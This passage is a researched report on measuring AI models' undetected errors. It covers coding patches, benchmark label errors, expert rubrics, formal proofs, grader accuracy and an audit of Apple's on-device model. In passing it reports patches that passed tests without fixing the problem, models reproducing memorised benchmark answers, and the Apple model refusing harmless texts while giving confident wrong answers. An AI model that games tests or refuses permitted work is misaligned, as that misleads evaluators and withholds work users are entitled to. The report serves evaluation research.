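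To account for disagreement between reviewers, METR had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval therefore counts as 50%. After this correction, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without it. Without the human patches, about 11 points of ordinary disagreement between reviewers would have been counted against the models.

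Many of the rejected patches gave correct results. The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was badly written. Verbose code that works may take the project more time to maintain, but it isn't a silent failure. The automatic score therefore overstates the number of patches a project could use by more than it overstates the number that work.

The reasons for rejection also changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also produced more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. One would expect that increase if better models' errors are harder to catch. Later improvements didn't continue the pattern. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved the quality.

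There is also no good evidence that the gap between automatic scores and maintainers' approval rates is growing. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap narrowed in one of the three projects.

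The models were also at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt, while human developers usually get comments on a patch and revise it. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and notes that newer models might do better.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on larger pieces of work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two big projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours each. The model passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a project could accept without changes.

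Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four didn't correctly do what the task required, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers took on an average task. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a patch can fail review and still save someone work.

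The 2025 reviewers knew they were judging a model's work, so they could have been unusually strict. The maintainers in the 2026 study didn't know this, but they still rejected many patches that had passed the automatic tests. Prejudice against AI therefore can't be the main reason for the gap between test results and expert judgments, although the two studies used different tasks and standards.

### Proofs and freelance projects

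A mathematical solution can have the right final answer and a bad argument. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade AI models' complete solutions to the six problems of that year's US mathematical olympiad. The best model scored 25% and the others less than 5%, although leading models were already scoring well in contests that asked only for a final number.

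Those scores are now out of date, because AI models have since proved results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. A proof in ordinary language still needs a careful reader, but models can now write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program check every step and catch any gap in the argument. People then need to confirm only that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

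No program can reliably score a floor plan or an advertisement. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. In one project, described by Clark in *Import AI 464*, the agent has to make a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different stone, along with realistic images of it in two colours of gold.

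At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Over the same period, scores on many automatically graded benchmarks came close to the maximum, so a buyer who looked only at those would have missed both how poorly agents did on these projects in 2025 and how fast they improved.

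Success rose more than sixteen-fold, but the share of failed projects fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, a factor of about 1.7. Under the break-even condition, a client would therefore let more bad work through if the share of failures they miss rose by more than about two thirds, for example from 6% to 11%. Such a rise is plausible, because 35.7% of the failures at launch were incomplete or malformed, with obvious faults such as a missing file or a video that stops halfway. If newer agents fail mainly by delivering complete work that contains a wrong measurement, clients could easily miss twice as large a share. The index doesn't measure how many failures clients miss, because its judges compare each result with a professional's version, which a client wouldn't have.

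### Right answers marked wrong

Experts also find cases where the model was right and the benchmark wrong. These label errors matter little while models are weak, but they can make up most of the apparent errors of a strong one. If a share q of the items have label errors, and the grader marks every answer to those items wrong, then label errors account for

q / (1 − s)

of the apparent errors of a model with a score of s. When 3% of the items have label errors, the formula gives these shares.

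| Model's score | Apparent errors per 100 items | Due to label errors | Share of apparent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 95% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 97% | 3 | 3 | 100% |

These shares are upper limits because a model can also match a wrong official answer by making the same mistake or by having been trained on that answer.

Label errors also make a new model's improvement look smaller than it is. On the 97 sound items, the model that scores 70% makes 27 errors and the one that scores 95% makes 2. Real errors have therefore fallen by a factor of 13.5, compared with a factor of 6 if calculated from the published scores. Checkers could miss a share of errors up to 13.5 times as large as before without letting more errors through.

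Tests that pass bad work have the opposite effect. Suppose automatic tests pass 30% of an old model's patches and 70% of a new one's, but half of the passing patches from each model are wrong. Actual errors then fall from 85 to 65 per 100 patches, a factor of 1.3, while the number of patches that fail the tests falls from 70 to 30, a factor of 2.3. Anyone who uses benchmark scores to estimate how many errors go undetected needs to know which of these faults the benchmark has.

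For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took questions from 15 established benchmarks, inspected those on which models disagreed with the official answer, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. Label errors accounted for some of the models' apparent failures, but on the resulting "platinum" benchmarks the best models of the time still made real mistakes, even on school-level word problems.

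Disagreement with the answer key is still a useful signal. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Yue and Vance examined 69 questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the official answer. The official answer was wrong on 63 of them, and the models' shared answer was right on 61.

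Those 63 questions are 1.2% of the total, but they could be nearly a quarter of the apparent errors of a model that scores 95%. The true rate of label errors may be higher, because this method can't find a wrong official answer that the models also gave. Yue and Vance selected questions where models from three companies contradicted the official answer. Kim and colleagues found that models often share wrong answers, but on a well-known exam that most models pass easily, a mistake in the answer key is often the more likely explanation.

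### How many items are faulty

Audits of harder benchmarks have found far more label errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82.

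Most of the flawed problems had tests that required something the description didn't mention. In one case, the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gave the function another name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three. OpenAI's engineers had tried to remove such problems when they created the benchmark in 2024, by having three experts review each candidate.

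The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, and the true share of flawed problems may be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so the flawed problems could in principle account for most of the remaining 19%.

But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce at least some of the benchmark's original fixes or problem descriptions. Unfair tests therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and readers can't tell from a score of about 80% which effect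 was larger. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. Its results are therefore compatible with METR's study, in which maintainers found acceptable patches that the tests had failed for only one of 27 problems. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, so they mainly found bad work that the tests had missed, whereas OpenAI's engineers mainly found good work that the tests had wrongly failed. Reviewing only one of these groups would give a one-sided picture of the benchmark.

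SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set, while human engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. If the engineers were right, the agent review missed more than half of the tasks whose weak tests inflate models' scores.

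By then, leading models passed 80.3% of the tasks in that set and failed 19.7%. If about 30% were broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if every failure was on a broken one. The label errors must therefore have helped models on some tasks, or at least not stopped them from passing. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed items can promote weaker models and penalise better ones, which could happen here if one model is better at guessing what the hidden tests require.

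Mathematics benchmarks can be just as hard to check. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. But in May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42%.

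The correction changes what the earlier results mean. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch had concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for models at the time, after allowing 10% for errors. With errors in 42%, faulty problems could account for nearly all the unsolved ones. The actual share is probably lower, since some of the errors may have been in problems that models had already solved. Still, researchers had apparently treated many wrong official answers as evidence of the models' limits, and finding those errors took help from AI models. When a problem takes an expert hours or days to solve, both the official answer and a model's answer take a lot of work to check.

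Epoch now also audits other organisations' benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced its Benchmark Reviews in early October 2026, and two weeks later Mantell and Stewart reported new results. Epoch had rated one benchmark Verified and three Flawed, and didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on another four. Someone comparing models on those four can't tell how many of the recorded errors were the models' own.

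## How specialised grading works

Much professional work has no single right answer, and where official answers exist, experts keep finding mistakes in them. Evaluators therefore need ways to grade the work itself. They can score it against a list of criteria, compare it with a professional's version, mark every step, or have a program check a formal proof. They can also weight each error by the harm it would do.

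### Rubrics written by professionals

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests how models respond in conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion states one expectation, such as sending a patient to emergency care when necessary, and carries positive or negative points. The grader decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the number of points earned divided by the maximum possible.

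A rubric that adds up points can give the more dangerous of two responses the higher score. Suppose a man asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining the likely causes, 5 for advice on what to do meanwhile and 4 for plain language. A response that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 15 of the 25 points, or 60%. A response that only tells him, in plain language, to call an ambulance earns 14 points, or 56%.

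*ClinConsensus* calls this compensatory scoring, because strengths can make up for failures. Its own benchmark requires a response to meet all its thresholds at once. Physicians can also give a vital criterion more points, but *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set the weights by hand, with no clear reason why one criterion should count more than another. *GAPS* generates its rubrics automatically from medical guidelines, which makes the source of each criterion clearer, but models don't always write good criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading, cites a test in which AI judges were about 27% more accurate with experts' criteria than with model-written ones.

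An average score also hides how much a model's answers to the same question vary. HealthBench therefore has a worst-of-several measure, in which evaluators score k responses to each question, keep the lowest score, and average the results across questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance on HealthBench drops by a third in the worst case. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same measure to 60 other medical cases, with ten responses to each. The specialised model MedGPT lost about a third of its score when only the worst of the ten counted, and Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds.

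A hospital may give out thousands of a model's answers, though each patient sees only one. If the model leaves out the advice to call an ambulance in 5% of its answers, independently each time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will omit it. But the lowest mark in a group is also the one most likely to be a grading mistake. A grader that wrongly marks down 5% of good answers will do so at least once in about 40% of groups of ten good answers, so a low worst-of-ten score could be due to either the grader or the model.

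A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its scores after adjusting for response length, because a model could otherwise gain points in automatic grading by mentioning everything a physician might have listed.

### Blind comparison with a professional's work

Whoever writes a rubric has to anticipate what a good answer will contain. OpenAI avoided this in GDPval by asking experts which of two pieces of work they preferred. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals averaging 14 years' experience. One accounting task, which *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses as an illustration, is a profit-and-loss report for a music tour.

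A model receives the same request and files as the professional. Another expert from the occupation then ranks the two unlabelled pieces of work. In the first results, covering 220 of the tasks, experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the professional's or better.

The labels are easy to remove, but graders can still identify the author of a piece of work from its style. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert with a low opinion of AI could have marked down work with these traits.

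Experts also reward presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, particularly the formatting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. At least some of that gain probably came from appearance. An expert who prefers the tidier of two tour reports may never recalculate the profit, so a winning report can still contain a silent failure.

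### Marking every step

Graders are less likely to overlook an error when they have to judge each step separately. Experts graded this way for Hard2Verify, a set of olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues used to test AI checkers. The experts could consult the official solutions, and they gave no credit for a step that relied on an earlier mistake. A solution counted as wrong if any step was wrong.

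This standard is much stricter than an average over steps. The solutions had about nine steps each, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, will get all nine right only 63% of the time. The standard is appropriate for a proof, because a false step can't support a conclusion, but it would be too harsh for a market report in which a wrong aside doesn't affect the recommendation.

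Strict marking can also make one mistake look like many. If the third of nine steps is wrong and all the later steps depend on it, the grader counts seven wrong steps. Asking the grader to find only the first wrong step avoids this, but that task is harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 86% at judging whole solutions and 52% when it also had to identify the first mistake.

### Weighting errors by severity

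If graders treat every error as equally bad, their scores don't distinguish a clumsy sentence from a dangerous diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

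GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 3% of those losses were catastrophic, they made up less than 2% of all its work. But nobody rated the severity of errors in the work that won, so this figure excludes any dangerous mistake that an expert missed in a polished report they preferred.

To turn such ratings into a score, an evaluator has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one catastrophic error. Say one model makes 30 minor errors in 1,000 tasks, while another makes 10 minor errors and 1 catastrophic one. If a catastrophic error counts as 10 minor errors, the second model is better, with 20 points against 30. If it counts as 100, the second model is worse, with 110 points against 30. The ranking changes at a weight of 20, so an evaluator should publish the weights, or at least the number of errors in each category.

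AI graders may judge the severity of errors differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 university students rate descriptions of photographs from 0 to 100. Each description had one error, in a person's age or gender or in the colour or type of their clothing. When the students could see the photograph, they scored descriptions with the wrong colour about 20 points lower than those with the wrong age. GPT-4o scored the two almost the same. Of the models tested, only Doubao ranked the four kinds of error in the same order as the students, but it distinguished between them less clearly.

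People also disagreed about which errors were worst. In an earlier experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted, participants thought colour errors were the worst, while the students thought gender errors were. A wrong shirt colour is also very different from a wrong drug dose. The study gives a reason to test an AI grader's severity ratings against those of people in the relevant profession, but it can't be used to predict how the grader will do there.

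### Formal proof checking

In mathematics, a program can replace the grader if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

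Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors this work exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but in 34 places the agents and staff had to resolve a more notable problem. The most substantial problem involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification of finite simple groups. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that they found an issue in a published argument for this theorem and proved the theorem another way. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

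Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed and would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because someone could prove it and think they had proved the real theorem.

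The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no larger family. According to the post, Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left a real group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and no proof could pass. But if a definition were too broad, the claim would still be true, so a successful proof is weaker evidence against that kind of mistake.

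Some mismatches between a paper and its Lean code are easier to find. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts about 290 results that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered its main theorem.

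The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, with a proof that wrongly factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, but the written one was still wrong.

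Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares Anthropic's formal proof with the papers it draws on. The final statement is the right one, but some intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be an error in the formal proof or the papers. They matter mainly to someone who wants to reuse a lemma from a paper and assumes that Lean has checked it.

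### Testing the graders

When there is no official answer, evaluators often test graders by how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead if most of the marks are the same. In HealthBench's grading data, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time.

Two common measures allow for this. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Macro-F1 averages a grader's performance on the "met" and "not met" criteria, calculating each as

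F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of times the grader correctly gives that mark, FP the number of times it gives the mark wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given the mark but didn't. The grader that marks everything as met has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.44. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's AI grader, scored 0.709.

Physicians themselves often disagree when grading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct, and pairs of them agreed 84% of the time on average (kappa 0.61). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of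 the variation in marks, so unusually harsh or lenient graders explained little of the disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad responses and split on borderline ones.

The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question was ambiguous or left out information a physician would need, but no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Writing clearer test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

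Agreement between human experts is also the standard for judging AI graders. On GDPval, pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. The grader was based on GPT-5 and agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it favoured output like its own. *Joules-to-GDP* used a different model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

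A test with a pass mark set in advance is more convincing, but how convincing depends on the pass mark. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked 159 responses without seeing one another's judgements or the AI grader's. The grader would pass if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 included their mean score. The second condition is easier to meet with fewer responses, because the interval is wider.

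A test with planted errors can reveal an error that every grader misses, which agreement between graders can't do. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicted something in the unaltered text, so a careful reader could find it without outside knowledge. For example, one manuscript gave a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract and 2.25 times in the results.

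Two AI models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the manuscripts. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with a one-sentence instruction to verify claims against the results, tables and figures. They found fewer errors when given the figures as well as the text. They also gave the clearly rejected papers at least 7 out of 10, while people had given them an average of 3.4.

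These figures come from two older models. No people searched for the same planted errors, so the figures don't show how much better a human reviewer would have done. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, although a person who rechecked 63 of its judgements agreed with 92% of them.

The detection rate also depended heavily on the kind of error. With the text alone and an ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the contradictory numbers, while Qwen found 28% and 1%. Neither found any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Changing the mix of planted errors could therefore make the same reviewer look competent or almost useless. A test should include the kinds of error that matter in the work and report a rate for each.

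### Estimating what graders missed

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a report and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If she finds about half of all errors, her 10 imply a total of about 20. In general,

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors in common,

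which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16 different errors, so they probably missed about 4.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If the reviewers had found 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 7 missed errors, and with 8 in common it would be 1. It also assumes that an error the first reviewer caught is no easier for the second to catch than any other. If the report contained another 10 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, they would still find the same 16 and estimate that they had missed 4, when they had missed 14. Two AI reviewers with similar training could easily make this mistake, as could two accountants who trust the same faulty spreadsheet.

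If the grader's own error rates are known, an evaluator can correct the error rate it reports. Let e be the true error rate, d the grader's error detection rate, and a the share of right outputs that it flags by mistake. The share of all outputs that it flags is

r = e × d + (1 − e) × a,

and solving for e gives

e = (r − a) / (d − a).

Suppose a grader catches 60% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, and flags 12% of a model's outputs overall. The model's true error rate is then (12 − 5)/(60 − 5), or about 12.7%. If the grader flags only 6% of a newer model's outputs, that model's error rate is (6 − 5)/(60 − 5), or about 1.8%. The flag rate fell by half while the error rate fell by a factor of seven, because most of the outputs the grader now flags are good.

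When errors are rare, the estimated error rate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the newer model's estimated error rate would double from 1.8% to 3.6%. The estimate also depends on the detection rate. If the newer model's errors are subtler and the grader catches only 30% of them, the true error rate is 4%, not 1.8%. An evaluator who measured the detection rate on an older model's errors would then underestimate the newer model's error rate.

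### Sample size and cost

Detecting rare errors requires large tests. If a model makes a serious error in a share p of tasks, the probability of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. If a test of n randomly chosen tasks finds no serious errors, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks with no serious errors. If the test finds one, the evaluator needs about 4,700 tasks in total, with no second error, to make the same claim.

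The calculation assumes that the grader notices every serious error. If the grader catches only half, the test needs 6,000 tasks. At the 22% detection rate Alharbi measured, it needs about 13,500.

Expert grading on this scale is slow and expensive. Grading 200 solutions for Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, or about 2.5 hours each. At that rate, 3,000 tasks would take about 7,500 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. GDPval reviews were somewhat faster, averaging 109 minutes and $86 each, so 3,000 would take about 5,450 hours and cost $258,000. Patwardhan and colleagues based the cost on median wages and note that their experienced experts would probably be paid more.

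Evaluators can reduce grading time by sampling according to risk. Suppose that only the 5% of a clinic's tasks that involve drug doses could cause serious harm. An overall serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean a rate of 1 in 50 among the dosing tasks, and it would be enough to grade 150 of those and find no serious errors. At 2.5 hours each, that would take 375 hours instead of 7,500. But this works only if evaluators identify every kind of task that could cause serious harm. A letter that cancels the wrong patient's appointment might look routine, so the clinic should sort tasks by what would happen if they went wrong, and still check some that seem harmless.

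Another way to save money is to have an AI grader examine every output and let experts check only the ones it flags. This can work even with a weak grader. One that catches 22% of serious errors and flags 10% of all outputs would have to examine 13,500 outputs, but experts would review only 1,350 of them, in about 3,400 hours. The grader saves expert time whenever the share of errors it catches is larger than the share of outputs it flags.

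However, if the grader never catches a certain kind of error, as with the reversed trends in Alharbi's ordinary reviews, grading more outputs won't reveal it. The evaluator also needs to know how often the grader catches the model's real errors, which may be harder to find than planted ones. Experts can check this by reviewing a random sample of the outputs the grader passed. If they review 300 and find no serious errors, up to 1% of the passed outputs could still contain one. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 without relying on the grader's detection rate, they would have to review about 2,700 passed outputs, which would take about 6,750 hours, more than the first pass saved.

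## Undetected errors in systems people use

People rarely recheck AI work once they have accepted it. A mistake they notice may lead to a complaint, an incident log entry or a news story, but one that nobody notices leaves no record. Counts of known incidents therefore understate silent failures far more than they understate crashes and refusals.

The number of logged errors can even fall while the number of undetected errors rises. Suppose an office gets 1,000 reports a year from a model that is wrong 20% of the time, and its staff notice 70% of the errors. They log 140 errors and miss 60. A newer model is wrong only 10% of the time, but the staff notice only 35% of its errors, so they log 35 and miss 65. Logged errors have fallen by 75%, although slightly more bad reports now get through.

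How long an error goes unnoticed can be more informative than the number of errors found. If an error turns up after a year, everyone who used the work in that year missed it, and they may have missed others like it. Delays also make recent work look better than it is. Suppose an office uses a model to write reports, 10 bad reports get through every month, and each has a 10% chance of being discovered each month after that. The office will have found about 7 of the 10 from a year ago but only 1 of the 10 from last month. If it changed models in between, the new one will seem much safer even if it is just as bad. A fairer comparison would count only the errors found within, say, three months of delivery.

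### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a system that people already use questions with known answers. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) did this with a small language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers run on customers' devices. Apps can show the model's answers to users without anyone checking them first.

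The model also had to state its confidence in each answer. On factual questions, this confidence averaged almost 99 out of 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues collected 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones from 15 features that a user could see, such as the answer's length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence.

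The classifier's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.55 that wrongly flags 10% of right answers will catch only about 13% of wrong ones.

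Pandey and colleagues describe this as statistically equivalent to chance, by which they mean an AUROC below 0.60, the minimum they chose for a filter to be even slightly useful. The 95% confidence interval for the simpler classifier was 0.525 to 0.571, so the visible features carried a little information, but too little to be useful in practice.

This complicates the claim that better models make less visible errors, because the Apple model is weak and its errors already had almost no visible signs. The same test on three other small models gave AUROCs of 0.54 for Gemma, 0.59 for Llama and 0.64 for Ministral. (The paper says that the Apple model's errors were the hardest to spot, but its own figure for Gemma is slightly lower.)

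The form of the answers probably explains much of this. Zhou and colleagues found that AI checkers caught weak models' errors more easily, but those models had written out their reasoning, which could contain contradictions. A short answer has no reasoning to inspect, and a wrong date looks like a right one whichever model wrote it. The audit therefore provides little evidence about long reports, where a weak model has more chances to make a noticeable error.

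Users could still learn that the model as a whole is unreliable. About 72% of its confident answers in the test were wrong, so someone who looked up five of them would almost certainly find an error. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, the chance of finding an error in five answers is only about 10%. People may therefore learn to distrust a weak model even if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong, but they have little reason to start checking a strong model's answers.

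The audit involved no human readers, and the classifier didn't consider whether an answer made sense. A reader who knows the subject would catch some of the errors from their content, but one who is asking because they don't know the answer has little basis for doing so. Finding out how many errors such readers accept would take a study of real users.

Such a small model is also not mainly meant for trivia. When it summarised emails, news and technical discussions, an AI judge found 86% of its summaries faithful to the source, the best result of the four models. But it refused to summarise 18% of the texts, which is annoying but visible to the user. All of the refused texts were harmless, and the other models refused none.

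### Asking the model several times

Pandey and colleagues also tested a consistency check, which asks the model the same question several times and withholds the answer if the responses differ. A model that is making something up may give a different answer each time. The check needs no access to the model's inner workings, so any app developer could add it.

One test of the check used 76 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. Without the check, the model confidently invented an answer to 75% of the questions. With the check, using five samples per question, that fell to 2.6%, or 2 of the 76. However, the right response to every question was to decline or to challenge the premise, so a program that refused to answer anything would have had a perfect score.

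The cost is clearer on 103 factual questions that did have answers.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| With the check | 24 | 5 | 74 |

These counts follow from the paper's percentages. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions, and the check withheld 20 right answers along with 54 wrong ones. That could be worthwhile for questions about medicines but not for a pub quiz. A developer can make the check less strict, which lets through more right answers and more wrong ones. Running the model five times also uses more battery and takes longer.

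The check worked much better than simpler alternatives. On free-form factual questions, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.75, while stated confidence, hedging and length all scored between 0.51 and 0.56. On school mathematics problems, agreement scored 0.79 and length 0.68, perhaps because the model wrote more on hard problems. Under the bell-curve assumption, a filter with an AUROC of 0.75 that wrongly flagged 10% of right answers would still miss more than 60% of the wrong ones.

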